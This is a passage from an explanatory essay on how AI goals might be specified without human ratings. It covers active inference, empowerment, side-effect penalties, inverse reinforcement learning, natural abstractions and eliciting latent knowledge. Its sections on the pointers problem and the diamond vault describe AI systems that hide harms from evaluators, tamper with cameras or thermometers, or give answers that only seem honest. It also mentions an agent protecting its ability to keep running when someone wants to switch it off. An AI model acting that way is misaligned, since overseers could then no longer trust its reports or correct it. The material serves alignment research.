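Friston's reply answers the objection, but only by putting the goal into the expectations, which are then not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Somebody in a famine has every reason to predict hunger, but under active inference they must "expect" to be fed, or they would have no reason to look for food. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark call such expectations optimistic predictions, and give the example of expecting adequate glucose levels throughout a famine. In Schwartenbeck and colleagues' version, the expectations that represent goals stay fixed whatever the agent senses. In Anscombe's example, $\tilde{P}$ corresponds to the man's shopping list, although it is written in the same notation as the detective's record.

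The notation makes this easy to miss. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) notes that the literature often uses the same symbol for an agent's preferences and for the probabilities its model implies, although the two usually differ. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes planning of this kind as a notational variant of ordinary Bayesian decision theory, provided the utility of an outcome equals the logarithm of its prior probability. On that reading, specifying $\tilde{P}$ amounts to specifying a reward function.

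If the agent used its actual forecasts as its preferences, nobody would have to set them, but the agent would try to keep the world as it was in its training data. For example, a robot trained on footage of an emergency ward would find a day without injuries surprising, so it would try to avoid one.

In the dialogue, Thornton makes a related point with four camera robots at a football ground. All four reduce surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the image, the first robot moves to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second does nothing. The third wanders off and ends up in a back room looking at a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that only one possible robot would have the lowest average surprise in that environment, and that evolution or a robot designer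 would select it.

In animals, evolution plausibly sets the expectations. It favours those that help an animal survive, which may or may not include kindness to others. A newly built robot has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to choose its expectations. Active inference is therefore a way of representing a goal, and it gives little support to the view that alignment needs no human input.

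### Curiosity

A designer could also leave the preferences out. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) points out that expected free energy then reduces to information gain. An agent that maximises information gain is curious, seeking out whatever will teach it most about the world. This goal depends only on the agent's own uncertainty, and it can be very useful for training a world model.

But curiosity doesn't include concern for people. A curious robot that has never closed its gripper on a child's hand could learn a good deal from doing so, including how the child screams. Once the robot could predict the scream, it would lose interest, but it would have no reason to avoid causing another one. People are hard to predict, so the robot might give them a lot of attention, possibly in ways they wouldn't like.

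### Measuring how much somebody can do

More promising objectives are about people's options. The idea is that being able to do more makes most goals easier to reach, so an assistant can help someone without knowing what they want. This might also avoid a weakness of human feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, notes that most preference data capture short-term wishes, and that training on such data may not serve people's long-term interests.

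The usual measure is empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about its future state. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

where $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S_T$ is the state at the end of it and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much better one could predict where the agent ends up if one knew what it did. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions.

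Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. Before they choose, there are four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing their choice removes all of that uncertainty, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If the doors are locked, they stay in the hall whatever they do, so their empowerment is 0. It would also be 0 if the doors opened onto rooms at random, because the person couldn't choose which room they entered.

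A world model can estimate all of these quantities, but the designer has to decide whose actions go into the formula. If the formula uses the AI system's own actions, the system has an incentive to gain as much control as possible, which is the danger Bostrom describes. For the formula to help people, the designer has to specify which parts of the model represent a person and what counts as that person's action.

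### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested this in a simple grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, either in a corner or the centre. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. They compared an assistant that raised the person's empowerment with one that inferred the goal from the person's movements. Each figure is the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal.

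| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal, treating every space as a candidate | 90% | 50% |

When the inferring assistant failed, it had put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. But an assistant given the right candidates was faster than the empowerment assistant. In the centre layout, the person needed 2.6 steps on average with its help and 4.8 with the empowerment assistant's.

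Du and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a bonus for empowerment, which it estimated from how widely the lander's position varied across ten random simulations. This is good evidence that the bonus helps real people, but it only supplemented a reward that both copilots got for landing in the right place.

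In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) removed nearly all of the task reward and trained helpers to increase the number or variety of states that another agent could reach. In one test, a helper gave out three kinds of resource to two consumers without knowing what they liked. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time with random handouts, 7–8% with the trained helper, and 8% with a helper trained on their actual preferences. In a foraging game, another helper did about as well as one that shared its partner's reward. A helper that tried to visit as many different states as possible, which is close to curiosity, did far worse.

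Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in larger environments. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward. They also proved, for sufficiently long time horizons, that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

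where $\mathcal{E}$ is now the empowerment that a person has given how they actually behave, $\mathcal{J}$ is their average reward over all the goals they might have, and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose better actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least some success on average. But the proof assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. Real people care a great deal about a few things and not at all about most, so the theorem says little about whether they will get what they care about.

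The newest of these systems is a coding assistant. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence over the result, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They took programs written by a language model and cut each one off at a random point. They used another language model to find the longest continuation whose negative log probability stayed below a threshold $\eta$, and trained the assistant to suggest that continuation.

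Nobody rated any suggestions during this training. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one that made longer suggestions. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant. Of the systems in this section, this one comes closest to getting a useful goal from prediction alone, since its goal is based mainly on a language model's estimate of what comes next.

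People's judgements still affected the result. Ellis and colleagues chose $\eta$ after a pilot study that asked programmers which versions they preferred. Du and colleagues tried weights for the empowerment bonus between 0.00001 and 10 and kept 0.001, which led to the most successful landings by simulated pilots. These choices take far less work than rating thousands of outputs, but in both cases the researchers needed some way to recognise good help before they could choose a value.

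### When people want fewer options

The weight in Lunar Lander matters because landing leaves the craft with fewer places it can go. When Du and colleagues set the weight too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

People often choose to have fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. The family does not want an assistant to interfere with that decision. Somebody who asks a casino to refuse them entry is also giving up an option, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would have a reason to talk them out of it.

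Myers and colleagues measure empowerment from how people actually behave. If the person in the hall always goes to the same room, their choice carries no information and the formula gives 0 bits, even with every door open. An assistant could therefore raise the score by steering people toward situations in which they are undecided. A programmer wants this from a coding assistant, but someone who has already decided whom to marry might not want an assistant to reopen the question.

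The formula also treats all options as equally important. If one of the four rooms becomes unreachable, empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 1.6. It falls by the same amount whether the room contains old newspapers or the person's daughter. A designer could give some rooms more weight, but would then have to decide which rooms matter or infer that from what people want.

The time span also changes what counts as help. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, the other agent wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked far enough ahead stayed out of the way. One that looked only a step or so ahead, but gave weight to later steps too, blocked the entrance because an agent in a dead end has few places to go next. The researchers also tested Du and colleagues' method with horizons from 1 to 12 steps, both on this grid and on another where the helper had to hold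 a door open. Only a horizon of 2 steps worked on both. They couldn't have learned from the model that 2 was the right number, and could tell only because they knew about the apple.

### When helping one person harms another

Most of these experiments involve one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 layouts of a small grid in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while the bystander pursued their own goals. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

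| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm anybody, but their objective didn't include the bystander. In some layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. When the assistant could freeze people and was trying to infer the user's goal, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

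Raising empowerment was clearly the better objective for the more capable assistants, but the reason may not be reassuring. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant rarely froze the bystander because its calculation assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had little to gain from stopping them. It might have behaved differently under a different assumption.

Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight, in layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

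Somebody also has to choose whether the system maximises or minimises a person's empowerment. Myers and colleagues warn that it would be trivial to train an "assistant" that minimises it, and that politicians could use one against their opponents.

### Penalties for side effects

A more modest idea is to give a system an ordinary task and penalise it for changing anything else. This would cover hazards that nobody thought to list. In attainable utility preservation, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out, the designer supplies a task reward $R$, some auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$ and a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. The agent then maximises

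$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0) \big|$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most auxiliary reward of type $i$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$. SCALE keeps the penalty in proportion, and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for carrying a box straight across a table, which would break a cup, and 9 for going round. The only auxiliary reward, for stacking cups, is worth 8 if the robot does nothing or goes round, and 0 if the cup breaks. With a scale of 8 and $\lambda = 5$, the direct route scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour scores 9, so the robot goes round and leaves the cup intact, even though the task reward does not include the cup. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the direct route scores 9.5 and the robot breaks the cup.

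The auxiliary rewards need not have anything to do with what people value. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough for agents to complete their task and avoid many side effects. The paper calls this rather surprising. It is probably the best result for anyone who hopes to get safety from a formula. An agent that stays able to earn one arbitrary reward apparently leaves much of its environment intact.

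Relative reachability works similarly, but it penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares it with a simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. With the simpler penalty, an agent that has already done something irreversible has no reason to avoid doing more damage. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both avoided this problem and two other bad incentives, provided that the baseline was to do nothing at each step. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have completely solved the problem of side effects, since there may be bad incentives they haven't considered.

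Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline. It makes sense for a kitchen robot, but a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. As Yang and colleagues point out, attainable utility preservation measures what the agent can do, not what people can do. If injuring a child's hand doesn't change how well the robot can stack cups, the penalty for the injury is 0.

The penalty also counts improvements. Suppose a robot is fetching a cup when a pan catches fire, and the flames are about to reach the curtains. If the robot puts a lid on the pan, it will still be able to do many things in the kitchen that it couldn't do if it let the fire spread. The formula penalises the robot for using the lid because this difference is large. The designer could penalise only losses of ability, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* explains that counting changes in both directions helps to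 avoid giving the agent a reason to protect particular abilities. One of those might be the ability to keep working when somebody wants to switch it off.

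## Can human values be read out of a model that contains people?

Empowerment and side-effect penalties do not depend on knowing what people want. But a robot in a home has to predict what people will do as well as how objects will move. If its world model correctly predicts that a mother will pull her child's hand away whenever it gets close to the gripper, the model contains some information about what she wants. A designer could try to extract this information and use it as the robot's goal, so that nobody would have to define human values or rate the robot's behaviour.

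One way to read human values out of a model is to infer them from what people do. Another is to look inside the model for a concept of human values that it has already learned. Both fit the human-data reading, which holds that a system picks up values by learning to predict people. With either method, predicting what people will do is easier than telling which facts about them count as their values.

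### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is used to find a policy that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the problem by trying to infer a reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour. If a person in the two-room corridor always goes left, toward room A, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B is an obvious explanation.

More than one reward function can explain a person's behaviour. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, note that every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. No action is then better than any other, so a reward of zero explains anything the person does.

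The usual remedy is to assume that people are noisily rational, which researchers also call Boltzmann-rational:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Such a person nearly always picks an action that is much better than the rest, but chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good. With two actions, the choice probabilities follow the same curve that RLHF uses for comparisons, so someone who goes left 88% of the time must value Left about two points more than Right. A reward of zero no longer fits this behaviour, because it would make them go left only half the time.

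This assumption allows for random mistakes, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If somebody leaves home without an umbrella every rainy morning, the method will infer that they like getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated errors lead to wrong inferences, and they list other systematic errors, such as forgetfulness, false beliefs and a lack of planning.

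Researchers can make the problem easier by supplying more of the answer. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning how different agents weigh different values, given a list of the relevant values drawn up in advance. It tests the method on simulated firefighting and on route choice in a road network.

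### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot learn people's mistakes from the same data as their values without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$, which includes all of the person's skills and biases, turns $R$ into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. We can observe only the policy.

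The theorem gives the observer every advantage. It assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and so can predict what they would do in any state. Even so, for every reward $R$ and every policy $\pi$ there is a planner for which $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Behaviour therefore fixes only which planners go with which rewards, and it doesn't rule out any reward. At least five pairs fit the mother who pulls her child's hand away:

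| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep the child safe | Fairly sensibly |
| To let the child get hurt | By picking the plan that serves her goal worst |
| Nothing (the reward is always 0) | By reflex, whatever the reward is |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the movements she makes | By taking the action with the lowest immediate reward |

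The second pair comes from a general trick. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Somebody who maximises $R$ acts exactly like somebody who minimises $-R$. An assistant that chose the wrong explanation would work against the person it was meant to help. Watching the mother in more situations wouldn't reveal the error, because both explanations fit whatever she does. This ambiguity is worse than the ordinary kind in inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can reduce by watching a perfectly rational person in many environments.

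Most of these pairs are obviously silly, and a scientist would normally prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure how complicated each pair is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given any pair, a short piece of code can apply $p$ to $R$ and get the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the last three pairs in the table need only the policy and a line or two of extra code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so those two are about equally simple. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether the mother wants her child to be safe or hurt.

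Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is probably more complicated than the silly ones, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that the sensible pair is more complicated is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0, but only by already knowing the sensible pair.

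### How much the theorem rules out

The observer in the theorem already has a perfect model of the person's behaviour, so a better world model would not help. A model of the mother's brain might rule out some of the pairs, for example by showing that she compares several plans before she moves. But somebody would still have to decide which processes in her brain represent what she wants and which are mistakes.

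People do infer each other's wishes, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone. The two researchers regard their result as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people may not answer honestly and that the phrasing of a question can influence the answer, so an observer needs to know when to believe them.

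The necessary assumptions might be modest. For example, assuming that people usually choose what they think is better over what they think is worse already excludes the second and last pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will suffice. Their theorem is therefore a serious problem for the no-input reading, but not for the human-data reading if developers supply the assumptions.

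Human writing might contain human values, because people constantly comment on who is being foolish or acting against their own interests. A model that predicts text well must learn to predict these judgements. Developers would still have to decide that the system should rely on them, but they wouldn't have to write them down.

Another problem is that even perfectly rational people would care about much more than they can show through their actions, as De Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. You may want strangers on another continent to be happy, but if none of your choices affects them, your behaviour contains no evidence of it.

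### What people leave behind

A robot can learn what people value from the results of their actions, as well as from watching them act. Shah and colleagues argue that when a robot arrives in a place where people have been living, those people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been careful not to break it.

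Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times. If she didn't care about the vase, she might have had a 50% chance of breaking it each time, so it would have survived with a probability of about 3%. If she did care, and had only a 1% chance of breaking it by accident each time, the probability would be about 95%. An intact vase is therefore about thirty times as likely if she cares. The robot can't learn much from the room about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

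Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning to whole reward functions:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, s_{-1}, a_{-1}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and $\theta$ is a list of weights for features such as the number of broken vases. The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have led to $s_0$ over the last $T$ steps. The algorithm looks for the weights that make $s_0$ most likely, and the robot adds the resulting reward to the one Alice gave it.

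In a set of small grid worlds, they compared this with two penalties for side effects. One penalised any change to the features, and the other, relative reachability, penalised making states harder to reach.

| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferring from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
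| Apples to pick, but no stated task | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task includes this | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, but the task leaves this out | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with the simplest penalty broke the toy train because this stopped the train from changing position. Shah and colleagues' robot left the train alone. It also picked apples without instructions, because somebody must have put the two apples in the basket. In the battery test, one battery was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, which would explain the missing battery almost as well.

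In the last test, no sensible route would have taken Alice near the vase, so the vase's survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked into it. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it considered routes on which she would have had to go around it. Shah and colleagues give a more worrying example of the same problem. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. This hardly matters for a household robot but could matter for a much more capable system.

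The method relies heavily on information supplied by the researchers. Shah and colleagues assumed that Alice was noisily rational, told the robot exactly how the environment works, and wrote the features by hand, including the one for broken vases. They also had to choose how long Alice had been acting. If the robot assumes she has had 100 steps to pick apples but sees only two in the basket, it infers that she doesn't want apples very much.

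*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these requirements. One neural network learns the features from unlabelled experience. Others learn to predict the person's last action and the state before it, which lets the algorithm simulate backwards from the observed state. The algorithm then simulates forwards from where the simulated past began, using its current estimate of the reward. If an unbroken vase is more common in the backward simulations than in the forward ones, the algorithm increases the reward for unbroken vases.

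Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies. From ten snapshots of a "cheetah" running backwards, the algorithm inferred a reward function that led to an average score of 7,917. The snapshots came from an agent they had trained on the true reward, and that agent scored 13,361. From a single snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned to make the cheetah balance, although it sometimes fell over.

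The running tests were probably easier than inferring the values of real people, because the algorithm assumes noisily rational behaviour and the agent in the snapshots was trained to behave that way. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that the state of the real world results from many people acting at once. Hundreds of drivers pursuing their own goals can cause a traffic jam that none of them wanted. Lindner and colleagues don't expect the method to entirely replace other sources of information about rewards. If Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, a robot can't tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be.

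### What human values refer to

The alternative is to find a concept of human values inside the model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is difficult. Suppose an AI shows you pictures of several possible worlds and asks you to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in one of them, but most of the pictures don't show it. You give that world a low rank only if you see a mass grave in a news photograph. The AI may conclude that you object to mass graves in the news, and try to keep killings out of sight.

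The AI has learned about your estimate of how good each world is, but you care about the worlds themselves. You want people to be happy, not just to look happy to you. Whether a smile is genuine is a latent variable, meaning something a model infers rather than observes. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables in people's own models of the world, such as other people, trees and friendships.

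An AI's model of the world may be very different from a person's. It might be more accurate but have no variable that corresponds to "friendship", and then it isn't clear what it would mean for the AI to promote friendship. The AI could use the person's model instead, but that model may be wrong. Wentworth's extreme example is somebody who cares about the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, the AI can't make them happy.

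The pointers problem is to work out what the variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures wouldn't solve it, because they can't predict all the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

### Concepts that many minds might share

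Wentworth is fairly optimistic that many human concepts have counterparts in AI models. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he imagines a simulation of some people that is accurate at the level of individual molecules. In one sense, the simulation contains everything about their values. But "predictive power alone is not sufficient to define human values", because somebody would still have to find the values among the molecules, just as they would have to find the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest.

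Neural networks trained only to predict often represent a tree in a simple way, for example as the activity of one neuron or a direction in the space of activations. Wentworth explains this by saying that a tree is a natural abstraction. The exact position of each molecule has no noticeable effect on anything far away, but a few facts about the tree as a whole do. A predictor with limited memory has to discard most of the details and keep those facts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners, including people and neural networks, will therefore arrive at similar concepts.

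*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one model's latent variable is sure to have a counterpart in another. In the exact case with two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, the latent variable $\Lambda$ must satisfy

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

and $X_1$ and $X_2$ must be independent once $\Lambda$ is known. Two copies of a novel are a good example. Either copy alone is enough to find out the text, and once you know the text, the creases in one copy tell you nothing about the creases in the other. The text is therefore a natural latent variable, and two readers who have different copies can discuss the same story.

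Human values fit these conditions less well, since a single action reveals much less about a person's values than a copy of a novel does about its text. The conditions can still hold approximately, as they do in most of the interesting cases. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests another difficulty: if only predicting behaviour matters, the natural summary of a person may be what they tend to do, which leaves open which of those tendencies are mistakes.

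Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He has since become more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values themselves. These views are one researcher's judgement and are not based on measurements.

Even if the model contains a representation of human values, something has to make it the system's goal. Wentworth describes how this might happen almost by accident. Developers train a network to predict, then train it further on flawed data about what people want. If the network already has a good model of human values, using that model may be the easiest way to fit the data. The data would have to be good enough to single out human values, but too noisy for the network to learn how people produced it. Wentworth acknowledges that there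 may be no data that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success, and the whole path about 10% in the short term. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appears to do what people want.

Alignment by default in this sense still needs data about what people want, and human feedback is the obvious source. The model would learn a concept of human values through prediction, and feedback would then be used to select that concept.

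### Giving an existing search a new target

Developers could also select the concept directly. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes that they first find the network's internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. They would then find the part of the network that searches for ways to achieve goals, and rewire it to aim at that concept. People would not have to rate the system's behaviour, but they would have to choose the concept and recognise it in the network.

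Planners like RoboJEPA's would make the second step unnecessary, because their developers built the search as a separate component. In principle, they could replace the encoded goal photograph with a concept from the world model. An ordinary trained network might not contain a search that anyone can redirect, and discussion of Wentworth's proposal focused mostly on this problem.

One critic argued that search is slow, so training will favour shortcuts. A network that can do $10^{15}$ calculations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten or even a million, but then most of the work goes into deciding which plans to consider, and those decisions may still serve the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with rules of thumb about winning. If somebody changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, most of those rules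 would be useless.

Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for almost any goal. In a maze, for example, it helps to start by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight-line distance to the exit, wherever the exit is. He also pointed out that people can pursue very different goals at short notice, citing an acquaintance whose job had included finding housing for 13 people in two days, dealing with neighbours' complaints and moderating online debates. The critic eventually accepted that retargeting could plausibly work on a system with this structure, but still expected trained systems to be more specialised.

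The critic's view fits the finding by He and colleagues that MuZero's search mostly fails without its learned policy. But MuZero trained on one goal at a time. Agents that train on many goals, such as the humanoid robot in *BFM-Zero*, can already accept new ones, so how easily a system can be retargeted probably depends a good deal on its training.

Wentworth also expects human values to be harder to express in a network's internal language than a target such as the user's intention. He doesn't consider the method reliable enough for a superintelligence, because even a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

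### Good enough to predict, good enough to pursue?

A concept can be accurate enough for prediction but not for use as a goal. A predictor only has to be right about situations that actually come up, so vagueness about the rest does little harm. But a planner may steer toward exactly the situations where the concept is vague, as with the network of ratings in Byrnes's example. *The pointer resolution problem* raises the related objection to retargeting that any concepts a network has for what people care about could be very fuzzy.

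Lindner and colleagues' experiments show that learned features can be an excellent target for one simple task and useless for another. As a comparison with their full algorithm, they tested a much simpler method that rewarded an agent for matching the learned features of a single snapshot. They trained agents on this reward for a long time, then measured their scores on the true one. The cheetah scored 12,443 out of 13,361 for running backwards, far better than with the full algorithm, but the agent balancing a pole scored 6 out of 1,000.

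Some human concepts may not be among the learned features. Lindner and colleagues used the hand-written features when they returned to Shah's grid worlds. A network that learns without labels has nothing to mark the purple door as more important than any other location, since the door matters only because Alice wants the robot to go there.

In more recent parking experiments by Kim and colleagues, a planner that relied on a learned estimate of the distance to obstacles was often unsafe. Distance is a much clearer concept than human welfare, and they had trained the network specifically to measure it. Error margins and a hard constraint solved the problem there, but nobody knows how to calculate a comparable margin for welfare.

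### A report of what the model knows

A more modest goal is to get the model to report what it predicts, so that people can judge for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows that even this is difficult, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose video looks best to people. But some of these sequences may let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake picture of it.

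The AI's model has to represent the tampering in some form to predict the fake picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a "reporter", a component that uses the model's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. This training could produce either a direct translator, which answers from the model's information about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

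| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | "No" | "No" |
| Theft hidden by a perfect fake picture | "No" | "Yes" |

Training includes only cases like the first two, because people can't label the third correctly. The honest reporter therefore does no better in training than the human simulator. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator does better, because it copies their mistakes.

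Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras would be sensible, but a sufficiently clever plan might fool every camera. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary a lot with the model's internal state, since the human simulator uses only the video and the actions. In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center describes how a reporter could earn this reward without being honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

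These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, without claiming that it usually would. They think a reporter trained on easy questions could plausibly answer hard ones honestly too, because the model has already worked out what is happening and translating this may be the most natural way to answer. Researchers have since tested ways to elicit answers from language models without labels.

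Knowing where a diamond is doesn't require a theory of human values. But an honest reporter would help with values too, since people could ask it about whatever matters to them. In Byrnes's example of the robot that keeps people on morphine, those judging the robot's plans could ask whether the smiling people had agreed to it. The answers would make human feedback more reliable but wouldn't replace it.

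### When the model changes

Even a goal that refers to the right thing may lose its meaning as the system learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model describes. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, or don't appear at all, it can no longer use that definition to decide what to do. The fixed cost module in LeCun's design could lose its meaning in a similar way when the world model's latent variables change.

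Defining the goal by what the agent's sensors record would avoid the crisis, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because people care about the room's temperature, not the thermometer's reading. Such a goal would also give the agent a reason to tamper with the thermometer, as the AI in the vault might tamper with the camera.

De Blanc instead translates the goal from the old model to the new one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program searches for a translation $\phi$ from the new locations to the old ones, and a translation back, so that each model can predict the other's movements and observations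 as accurately as possible. If $U$ is the old goal, the value of a new location $x$ is the average of $U$ over the old locations that $\phi$ assigns to it.

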